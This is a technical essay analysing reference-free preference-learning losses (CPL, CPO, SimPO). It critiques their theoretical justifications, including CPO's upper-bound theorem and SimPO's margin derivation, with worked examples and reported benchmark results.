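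Hejna and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the annotator's reward, given unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model and a policy able to represent any distribution. At zero excess loss, the learned and true advantages give the same preference probability for every pair of segments. Summing over the possible last actions and using normalization removes one step from a segment. Repeating this until only single actions remain shows that the two advantage functions must agree.

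By Proposition 1, the learned advantage function is always the optimal advantage function for some reward, regardless of the amount of data. The proof takes the reward to be $\beta\log\pi$. The maximum-entropy objective then equals minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence from $\pi$, summed over the states visited, and $\pi$ maximizes it. This works for any normalized policy, including an untrained one, so the proposition doesn't show that the reward resembles what annotators want. Hejna and colleagues add that more preference data can only improve the implicit estimate of the annotator's reward, but Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample in the previous section shows that this fails when the policy class is too small.

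The constant that normalization removes from the advantage is still free in the reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, characterize all the rewards that share one optimal policy. Without discounting and with predictable transitions, they are

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)+b(s)-b(s'),$$

where $b$ is any function of the state. The policy determines the advantage completely but determines the reward only up to this choice.

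### Comparing scores across prompts

A response's log-likelihood can now be interpreted as either a reward or an advantage. In the previous section, responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 had log-likelihoods −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. If we interpret these as rewards, they are the true rewards shifted by an unknown constant that depends on the prompt. As advantages, they are the true rewards minus $V^*(x)=2.41$, so zero corresponds to a reward of $V^*(x)$.

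If another prompt's three responses have rewards 10, 11 and 12, the optimal log-likelihoods are again −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. We can't conclude anything from this match if we treat log-likelihood as a reward, because the hidden constants differ by 10. Treating it as an advantage lets us conclude that the best response to each prompt falls equally far short of what was achievable there. Under either interpretation, the log-likelihoods don't show that the second set of responses is better in absolute terms.

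"How much worse than optimal" can also mislead, because the soft value includes entropy. If a prompt has 100 equally good responses and no others, each has a log-likelihood of −4.61, although choosing any of them loses no reward. The 4.61 nats are the entropy lost by committing to one response. A fine poem will therefore score far below a correct one-word answer, and ranking the two by log-likelihood would mostly measure how many acceptable responses each prompt allows.

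Robot segments usually begin in different states, so CPL needs scores that can be compared between states, which the advantage provides. Standard preference datasets for language models compare two responses to the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels and both interpretations fit the data equally well. Hejna and colleagues suggested multi-turn dialogue as an application where the interpretations would differ, but knew of no multi-step preference dataset for language models at the time.

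### Policies with equal loss

Theorem 1 requires unlimited comparisons, whereas a finite dataset leaves the probabilities of uncompared responses open, as in the previous section. Hejna and colleagues describe this freedom exactly by rewriting the loss as a logistic regression. They collect the log-probabilities of all state–action pairs in one long vector, $\log\pi$, and describe comparison $i$ by a vector $x_i$ with 1 for each pair in the winning segment, −1 for each pair in the losing one and 0 elsewhere:

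$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\,x_i^{\top}\log\pi\big).$$

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $x_i$. Adding any vector $u$ in the null space of $X$ (so that $Xu=0$) to $\log\pi$ does not change the loss. Real datasets have far fewer comparisons than possible state–action pairs, so this null space is usually large. The loss is convex but not strictly convex, and many policies can minimize it.

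Their smallest example has one state and three actions. Annotators compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. Every row of $X$ is $(1,-1,0)$ or its negative, so the null space contains $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Subject to normalization, shifting the first two log-probabilities by the same amount or changing the third therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize the loss, though the second usually takes an action that no annotator has seen. Hejna and colleagues show that infinitely many policies minimize the loss whenever the null space includes a vector with nonzero entries for compared actions and the affected states also have unseen actions.

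This also limits what normalization achieves in practice. With $\beta=1$, the first action has an advantage of −0.69 under one of these policies and −2.30 under the other. The free constant remains, now as the probability assigned to unseen actions. DPO has the same null space, because subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ leaves $X$ unchanged.

### The bias regularizer

To choose among tied policies, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a pair of responses, the loss becomes

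$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

If both log-likelihoods rise by $\delta$, the ordinary loss doesn't change. With the regularizer, the argument of $\sigma$ rises by $\beta(1-\lambda)\delta$ and the loss falls, so among tied policies, the one that gives the compared responses the most probability has the lowest loss. In the three-action example with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss per comparison is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Without the regularizer, it is 0.69 for both.

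The gradient makes the mechanism familiar. Up to a common weight, a training step follows

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\lambda\nabla\log\pi(y_l)=\lambda\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]+(1-\lambda)\nabla\log\pi(y_w).$$

The bracket is the usual preference step, and the last term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a separate supervised term, as CPO does, but the bias regularizer performed best in their experiments. With this regularizer, however, the loss fits an unequally weighted difference of log-likelihoods, so its minimum need not reproduce the annotators' odds, and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

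### Results on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. For each task they trained a policy, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut out segments of 64 steps. They labeled pairs of segments using regret estimates from a separate policy with a 100% success rate. One dataset had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and the other had 20,000 segments with 10,000 comparisons.

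The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward model from the comparisons and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With the robot's state as input and sparse comparisons, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks, and it did better still with dense comparisons. With camera images as input, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth when comparisons were dense, but the two performed about equally when comparisons were sparse. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

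The labels came from the regret model that CPL assumes, so these results show that the method works when its assumption holds. With a few hundred human judgements on simulated walking and hopping, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on one hopping dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels don't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. They also report that several ways of computing the advantage, including $\beta\log\pi$, differed in practice although they are equal in theory.

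Cho and colleagues reran the MetaWorld comparison with labels they describe as possibly noisier. On the sparse dataset modeled on the original, CPL did worse than P-IQL on all six tasks. At picking objects from a bin, for example, CPL succeeded 26.5% of the time and P-IQL 72.4%. Cho and colleagues also dispute that the optimal advantage is the same as negated regret. Suppose a robot moves toward the goal and then wanders off because its policy is poor. The optimal advantage scores the first move as if optimal behavior followed, while their definition of regret, $V^*(s)-Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, uses the policy $\mu$ that produced the segment. CPL therefore treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. Their corrected method reached 87.2% on the bin-picking task.

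When a complete response is treated as a single action, nothing happens afterwards, so the two definitions coincide. They differ when annotators judge partial responses or individual steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the correction to that setting in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-4B trained with their method scored 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 44.5% for DPO and 63.9% for KTO, another preference loss. All three methods keep a reference policy, so these results don't show whether to drop it.

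### Logits as Q-values

If log-probabilities are advantages, a language model trained only to predict text should already contain advantages. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities with the same exponential formula that links $Q^*$ to $\pi^*$. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward, which closely parallels Proposition 1. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes an exact one-to-one correspondence between models that predict token by token and models that score whole sequences. It identifies this correspondence as a special case of the soft Bellman equation, the recursion for $Q^*$ above.

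Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use this link to extract a reward without further training. They show that next-token prediction solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally. The reward of a complete response comes out as

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The training data do not determine $V(x)$, since adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes no probability. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise finds the reward behind supervised fine-tuning unique only up to such state-dependent shifts. Li and colleagues accordingly prove a guarantee only for pairs of responses to the same prompt. Their bound on the error in the predicted preference is $\beta H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the response length and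 $\varepsilon$ the largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\beta=1$ and 100 tokens, the bound reaches 1 and becomes empty at an error of 0.02 nats per token.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the reward extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best trained reward model in the comparison (70.1%). On the hardest pairs its accuracy was 49.4%, no better than guessing, but the trained models ranged only from 38% to 56%. The extracted reward also depends heavily on the prompt, which someone has to choose. On pairs of academic texts, accuracy was 76.9% with a prompt describing academic standards and 32.0% with one describing literary standards.

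The theory assumes that whoever wrote the training text was acting optimally for the reward one wants to recover. Under that assumption, common responses are good ones, and Li and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on such a reward could amplify the original model's biases. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that, even after preference training, reward models that score a response by its log-probabilities generalize worse than those that compute a score from the network's internal representation, especially on responses unlike the training data.

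## CPO's argument that a uniform reference bounds the DPO loss

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) arrived at the bare loss for practical reasons in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), published three months after Contrastive Preference Learning. They wanted to improve a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and they objected to the memory and processing time that DPO needs for a second model. A uniform reference saves both.

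Xu and colleagues argue that the bare loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss, so minimizing the bare loss approximately minimizes the DPO loss. They don't use maximum entropy or advantages to justify the substitution. Later papers repeat the upper-bound claim. For example, *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to search engines, describes CPO as an approximation of DPO that minimizes an upper bound.

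### The theorem and its proof

The reference policy in Theorem 1 is not the starting model. It is an ideal policy $\pi_w$ that exactly matches the distribution of the preferred responses. Write $\mathcal{L}(\pi;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the DPO loss with a given reference and $\mathcal{L}(\pi;U)$ for the bare loss. The theorem is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;\pi_w)+C\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi;U),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

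The constant $C$ is zero or negative. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so adding it leaves the minimum where it was.

The proof begins by setting $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$, on the grounds that an ideal policy always gives the winner. The winner's reference term is then zero, and the argument of $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x).$$

To expand the logistic function, write $a=\pi(y_w\mid x)^\beta$, $b=\pi(y_l\mid x)^\beta$ and $c=\pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta$. The loss of one pair is

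$$-\log\frac{ac}{ac+b}=-\log a-\log c+\log(ac+b).$$

Adding $\log c$, which is this pair's share of $C$, removes the middle term. Since $c$ is a power of a probability, it is at most 1, and replacing $ac$ by $a$ can only make the remainder larger:

$$-\log a+\log(ac+b)\;\le\;-\log a+\log(a+b).$$

The right-hand side is the bare loss of the pair, and averaging over pairs gives the theorem.

The algebra is correct, but the opening assumption that the winner has probability 1 undermines the argument. Every other response, including the loser, must then have probability 0. This makes $c=0$, the DPO loss infinite and $C$ minus infinity, so the sum of the loss and $C$ is undefined. The proof requires only that $\pi_w(y_l\mid x)$ lie between 0 and 1, but the probabilities for one prompt must also sum to 1.

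### The inequality holds for any reference

The assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Take any reference policy that gives both responses a positive probability, let $c$ now stand for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)^\beta$, and write $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)^\beta$. The same steps lead to $-\log a+\log(ac+bw)$. Both $c$ and $w$ are at most 1, so this is again no larger than the bare loss, and

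$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi;U).$$

This repairs the theorem but weakens it as a justification. The inequality holds whether the reference is the starting model, a network with random weights or a model trained to prefer the rejected responses. DPO has a different optimum with each of these references, so a single loss can't approximate all three DPO losses.

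Suppose $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ in three comparisons out of four, and $\beta=0.1$. The bare loss is smallest when the policy's log-likelihood for $y_1$ is 11 nats above that for $y_2$. The DPO loss is smallest when $y_1$ is 111 nats ahead if the reference puts $y_1$ ahead by 100 nats, and when $y_1$ is 89 nats behind if the reference puts $y_2$ ahead by 100 nats. The bare loss bounds both DPO losses, although the optimal policy makes $y_1$ more likely in the first case and $y_2$ more likely in the second.

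### How loose the bound is

Suppose the reference is the starting model, both responses have a log-likelihood of −100, and again $\beta=0.1$. Before training, the pair's DPO loss and bare loss are both 0.693. The constant is −10, so the inequality only guarantees that the DPO loss is at most 10.693. Reducing the bare loss to zero would lower this bound only to 10, about 14 times the untrained model's DPO loss. Longer responses generally have lower log-likelihoods, which makes the bound even weaker.

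The constant in Theorem 1 can be made smaller. Let $z=\beta\log(\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x))$ be the policy's scaled log-ratio and $k=\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$ the reference's. The bare loss of a pair is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and its DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{k-z})$. A positive $k$ raises the loss by less than $k$ and a negative $k$ lowers it, so the DPO loss is at most the bare loss plus $\max(k,0)$. No smaller constant works for every policy. In the pair from the first section, the reference log-likelihoods were −40 for the winner and −35 for the loser, so $k=-0.5$. The DPO loss of 0.437 is therefore bounded by the bare loss of 0.644 with no added constant, whereas Theorem 1 gives a bound of 4.144.

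The same formula shows that $C$ can't be dropped, although Xu and colleagues state the theorem without it in their conference slides. An ideal reference prefers the winner, so $k$ is positive and the DPO loss is larger than the bare loss, which is the opposite of the inequality without $C$.

In the table below, the ideal policy's probability for the loser shrinks while its probability for the winner stays close to 1. $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy being trained assigns both responses the same probability, so the bare loss is 0.693 throughout.

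| Ideal policy's log-likelihood for the loser | DPO loss | $C$ | DPO loss plus $C$ | Upper limit on the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.974 | −0.5 | 0.474 | 1.193 |
| −10 | 1.313 | −1 | 0.313 | 1.693 |
| −100 | 10.000 | −10 | 0.000 | 10.693 |
| −1,000 | 100.000 | −100 | 0.000 | 100.693 |

As the loser's probability goes to zero, the upper bound on the DPO loss grows without limit, so it no longer constrains the loss. The sum of the DPO loss and $C$ does converge, to $-z$, but the theorem then reduces to $-z\le\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is true of any real number $z$ and doesn't involve the ideal policy.

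The limit $-z$ is also a doubtful target. Minimizing it pushes the two responses in every pair apart with the same weight, however well the policy already orders them. Rafailov and colleagues warned against this unweighted version of DPO.

### Why the minimum can differ

Minimizing an upper bound is a standard technique, but the bound must stay close to the target where the minimization ends. CPO's bound gets looser as training succeeds. In the third row of the table, the bare loss exceeds the DPO loss plus $C$ by 0.693. Once the winner is 50 nats ahead under the policy, the gap is 5.0, and it approaches 10 as the lead grows. At 50 nats the bare loss is 0.007, so training on it has almost stopped, while the DPO loss is still 5.007 and its gradient has nearly full weight.

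Using the ideal policy as the reference creates a further problem. Xu and colleagues describe it as the policy they aim to reach, but it doesn't minimize the DPO loss with that reference. When the policy equals the reference, every pair still has a loss of 0.693. If the recorded winner always wins, making the winner more likely relative to the loser than it is under the ideal policy lowers the loss further, so exact minimization would overshoot the ideal policy.

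The bare loss can still be derived exactly from the maximum-entropy objective, but the theorem doesn't connect it to DPO with the starting model as reference.

### The supervised term

CPO adds a constraint to the bare loss, so that the policy stays close to the preferred data:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal{L}(\pi;U)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi)\big]<\epsilon.$$

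A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a penalty added to the loss, and Xu and colleagues set the multiplier to 1. The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log\pi_w(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log\pi(y\mid x)].$$

Only the second part depends on $\pi$. If the winners in the dataset are samples from $\pi_w$, it is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning on them. The CPO loss is therefore

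$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues again use $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ to make the first part zero. The assumption is harmless here because that part is constant anyway.

The regularizer comes from Contrastive Preference Learning. In an appendix, Hejna and colleagues derive a behavior-cloning version of their loss using the same constraint and Lagrangian step as CPO. Their version keeps the policy close to the behavior that produced the dataset, while CPO's supervised term covers only the preferred responses.

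CPO's KL penalty averages over preferred responses and penalizes a policy that makes them unlikely, whereas the one in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses and penalizes those that the reference policy rarely gives. CPO's penalty doesn't depend on the starting model, so it doesn't restore the link to that model that the uniform reference removes.

The supervised term penalizes any drop in the winner's likelihood. If training lowers the log-likelihoods of winner and loser by 20 nats each, the preference term stays the same but the supervised term rises by 20. The supervised term also moves the optimum of the loss, as a later section shows.

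### Results with ALMA-13B

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned for translation. They trained it on about 2,000 sentences for each of five language pairs, translating both into and out of English. Each source sentence had three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. Two neural networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three without using the human translation as a reference. The highest-scoring translation became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. They trained for one pass through the data, about 170 update steps, with $\beta=0.1$.

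The figures below are average KIWI-XXL scores on test sentences from WMT, an annual translation competition.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Supervised term only | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| Bare loss only | 82.06 | 81.35 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

In translation from English, CPO also beat GPT-4 (83.83) and the competition winners (84.81). Neither of its two terms improved the model in that direction on its own, but together they raised its score by three points. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO comes from the supervised term. Adding that term to DPO gains 2.67 points from English, and then replacing the starting model with a uniform reference gains another 1.00. Into English, replacing the reference gains 0.01. By the thresholds that Xu and colleagues use, a KIWI-XXL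 difference of about one point agrees with human judgement roughly 75% of the time, while a difference of 0.06 agrees about half the time, no better than chance.

The bare loss and DPO score almost the same on their own, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the bare loss successfully approximates DPO. The results support the practical claim that developers could drop the second model in this setting without losing quality. They don't test the theorem, because the DPO runs used the starting model as the reference rather than the ideal policy, which nobody has. Similar translation scores also don't imply similar losses or optima.

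A simpler explanation may lie in the gradients. Both losses push the same log-ratio and differ only in how they weight each pair. At the first step, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the bare loss gives a pair a weight of 0.62 if the starting model favors the loser by 5 nats and 0.38 if it favors the winner by 5. The two methods therefore start with nearly the same updates when the two translations have similar likelihoods, and 170 steps may be too few for them to diverge much.

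Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the results, which could inflate CPO's scores. They checked this with BLEURT, a metric from a different family, and the BLEURT score for translations from English rose from 75.02 to 76.04. Human raters also judged 400 translations from Chinese, and the average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16, according to the slides. But BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 31.47 to 27.72 for English to German. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong systems.

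### When CPO's advantage disappears

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the training with the same starting model and settings. When they chose the preference pairs with the neural metric xCOMET-QE, CPO scored 92.75 on that metric for translation from English, and supervised training on the preferred translations scored 92.38. On chrF, which measures character overlap with a human translation, CPO scored lower than supervised training, at 47.69 versus 50.28.

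Xu and colleagues then always took the winner from the same source. When it was the human translation, CPO's xCOMET-QE score fell to 86.97, while supervised training reached 92.35. When it was GPT-4's translation, CPO scored 90.50 and supervised training 91.96. The quality of the losers matters too. When they replaced the natural losers with copies of the winners in which words had been randomly deleted and swapped, CPO's KIWI-XXL score for translation from English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13. The inequality holds for all these datasets, so it can't explain why CPO succeeds on some and fails on others.

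*X-ALMA* (2024), which extends the translation system to 50 languages, gives a stronger contrast between DPO with and without the supervised term. The starting model scored 90.1 on the COMET-22 metric when translating from English into Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. DPO alone lowered the score to 53.6, while DPO with the supervised term scored 90.2, the same as CPO. In this experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop, and removing the reference made no difference to the score.

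*X-ALMA* attributes the collapse to "over-rejection". The winning and losing translations often differ by only a few words, so lowering the likelihood of the whole loser also lowers that of most of the winner's words. The paper proposes multiplying the loser's score in CPO by a number between 0 and 1, much like the bias regularizer of Hejna and colleagues. Here, though, the number shrinks as the average log-likelihoods of the two translations get closer. This change raised COMET-22 to 90.6 and BLEU to 27.8, compared with BLEU scores of 22.2 for CPO and 26.5 for the starting model.

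CPO has nonetheless remained competitive in translation. *M^2PO* (2025) identifies it as the strongest baseline in a comparison that also includes DPO and SimPO.

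## SimPO's average log-probability and target margin

CPO scores a response by its total log-likelihood and relies on a supervised term to keep the policy in check. Four months later, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss that also has no reference model but needs no supervised term. They changed the score itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

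Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO divides each log-likelihood in the bare reference-free loss by this length, which turns the sum of token log-probabilities into an average. It also subtracts a constant $\gamma>0$, the target margin.

Suppose the winner has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the loser has 200 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −320 and −200 nats, so the loser's total is 120 nats higher even though its tokens are less likely on average. With $\beta=0.1$, the bare loss is 12.0. SimPO uses the averages instead, so with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the value inside the sigmoid is $2\times(-0.8+1.0)-1=-0.6$ and the loss is 1.04.

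The winner already has the higher average in this example, but the loss still pushes hard to widen the gap. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that a strong push continues until the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 nats per token here. At that gap, the pair still has half its maximum weight in the gradient, and the weight fades only as the gap grows further. In their four main settings, Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ of 2 or 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6, so the target gap was between 0.12 and 0.8 nats per token. At a gap of 0.8, the winner's tokens are typically 2.2 times as probable as the loser's.

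Substituting a uniform reference into DPO gives the bare loss. For SimPO to also be "DPO with a uniform reference", the same substitution would have to produce its division by length and its target margin.

### Why SimPO divides by length

A sum of log-probabilities falls with every token, so a loss that compares sums has to raise the probability of long winners a great deal before they overtake short losers. DPO mostly avoids this problem because it subtracts the reference policy's log-likelihoods, which also fall with length. If the starting model also gave the two responses above totals of −320 and −200, the argument of DPO's sigmoid would be 0, instead of the −12 that results when no reference offsets the difference in length.

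Meng and colleagues tested both changes on two versions of Mistral-7B. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setting, they took a finished chat model, had it write five responses per prompt, and paired the responses that a separate reward model scored highest and lowest. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The figures are win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

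| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Without normalization, the models produced long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

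*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran SimPO and got a different result. On the same Mistral chat model, removing the normalization changed the win rate from 30.2% to 30.5%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, the win rate fell from 55.6% to 49.2%. The choice of $\beta$ may explain some of the disagreement, since a value suited to average log-probabilities is far too large for summed ones.

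Besides reducing length bias, Meng and colleagues use the average log-probability because they regard it as roughly the quantity that guides generation, which happens without a reference model. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, often ranks them by this average. However, their own evaluations sampled tokens at random or took the most probable token at each step, and neither method ranks complete responses by their average log-probability.

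Neither reason derives the average from an objective. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, remark that SimPO's rationale "remains insufficiently explained" and try to explain it. They start from CPO's upper bound with a uniform reference, which uses total log-likelihoods, and then replace the totals with averages to match generation, so averaging is again a practical choice.

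### A theorem that derives the margin from a uniform reference

Wu and colleagues claim a full derivation. Their Theorem 3.1 replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with a uniform distribution $U$ and obtains

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad \gamma=\beta\big(\log U(y_w\mid x)-\log U(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where they take $\gamma$ to be a constant. Adding length normalization then gives the SimPO loss, and they conclude that SimPO is a special case of DPO.

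If $U$ gives all responses the same probability, the two logarithms in the definition of $\gamma$ are equal, so $\gamma=0$. The theorem then yields the bare loss, as in the second section, and a positive margin contradicts the theorem's premise.

In Remark 3.2, Wu and colleagues ask why winning and losing responses should have different probabilities under a uniform policy, and answer that the reward model's scores decide which response wins. That is true, but the probability that a response wins a comparison is a different quantity from its probability under $U$, just as a fair die is equally likely to land on 1 or 6 even in a game where 6 always wins. Only the probability under $U$ appears in the DPO loss.

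Their proof uses another definition, in which $U$ samples each token uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so $U(y\mid x)=V^{-|y|}$. This makes $\gamma$ depend on the lengths of the two responses. To keep $\gamma$ constant, the proof assumes that winners and losers come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary", but real winners and losers share a tokenizer and most of their common words.

Even under this assumption, the first formula fails because the difference still varies with length. If winners used a vocabulary of $V_w$ tokens and losers one of $V_l$, it would be $|y_l|\log V_l-|y_w|\log V_w$. Normalizing by length would make it constant, with $\gamma=\beta\log(V_l/V_w)$. For $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the winners' vocabulary would have to be about 39% smaller than the losers'. But $U$ would then be two distributions, and choosing between them would require knowing which response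 won.

### What "uniform" can mean for text

The two definitions in the theorem and its proof are different distributions, and they interact with length in opposite ways.

The uniform reference in the second section is a distribution over whole responses. It requires a maximum response length, gives each of the $N$ possible responses probability $1/N$, and cancels from the DPO loss.

Uniform next-token choice needs no cap. If the end marker is one of the $V$ tokens and counts toward the length, the probabilities $V^{-|y|}$ sum to 1, although the average response runs to $V$ tokens. This token-level uniform reference does not cancel. It adds

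$$\beta\log V\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

to the argument of $\sigma$. For $V=32{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser, the term is about 52. The loss then treats the pair as settled, whatever the policy's log-likelihoods within any ordinary range. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the term is −52 and the pair gets nearly the maximum gradient weight.

The effect follows from the corresponding objective, which penalizes divergence from the reference. For this reference, the divergence is $\log V\cdot\mathbb{E}[|y|]-H(\pi)$, so the penalty rewards entropy and subtracts $\beta\log V$, or 1.04, for every token. R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalizes length, adds a term of the same form, $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$. When Meng and colleagues tuned R-DPO as a baseline, they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1, all below 1.04. Using a token-level uniform reference is therefore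 equivalent to adding a strong length penalty to the bare loss.

Length normalization reverses which uniform reference cancels when two responses are compared. The score of a response becomes $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{U(y\mid x)}$. With the token-level reference, this is SimPO's score plus $\beta\log V$, which is the same for every response and cancels. The sequence-level reference instead adds $\frac{\beta\log N}{|y|}$, which doesn't cancel when the responses differ in length.

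| Reference | Term left in the DPO loss | Term left after length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over responses | 0 | $\beta\log N\,\big(1/\lvert y_w\rvert-1/\lvert y_l\rvert\big)$ |
| Uniform next-token choice | $\beta\log V\,\big(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert\big)$ | 0 |

The remainder in the first row can be large. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, $\log N$ is about 21,245 nats. For $\beta=2$, a 200-token winner and a 400-token loser, the remainder is 106.

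SimPO without its margin is thus exactly length-normalized DPO with a reference that chooses each next token uniformly. The bare loss is exactly ordinary DPO with a reference that is uniform over responses. "Uniform reference" describes both, but the meaning of "uniform" depends on the score. No entry in the table contains a constant such as $\gamma$.

### The margin as an offset for each pair

DPO also subtracts an offset inside $\sigma$, the reference policy's scaled log-ratio, which varies by pair. One could hope that some non-uniform reference makes this offset equal to $\gamma$ for every pair.

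In general, no reference distribution can reproduce SimPO's constant target margin $\gamma$ across all training pairs. Suppose annotators rank three responses to a prompt, A above B above C, and training uses all three pairs. With $\gamma=1$, the offset must be 1 for A against B and 1 for B against C. An offset from a reference is the difference between the two responses' scores, so the offset for A against C must be 2, but SimPO uses 1. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the offset would have to be both 1 and −1. Length normalization doesn't help, because each response still has a single score.

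The conflict disappears when each prompt has only one pair, as in the Instruct data. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) interpret $\gamma$ in this way. They imagine a good policy $\pi_\gamma$ that prefers the winner of every training pair by the same normalized ratio, and show that length-normalized DPO with $\pi_\gamma$ as the reference is SimPO. They set the ratio to $e^{\gamma}$, but the two losses match only if it is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$.

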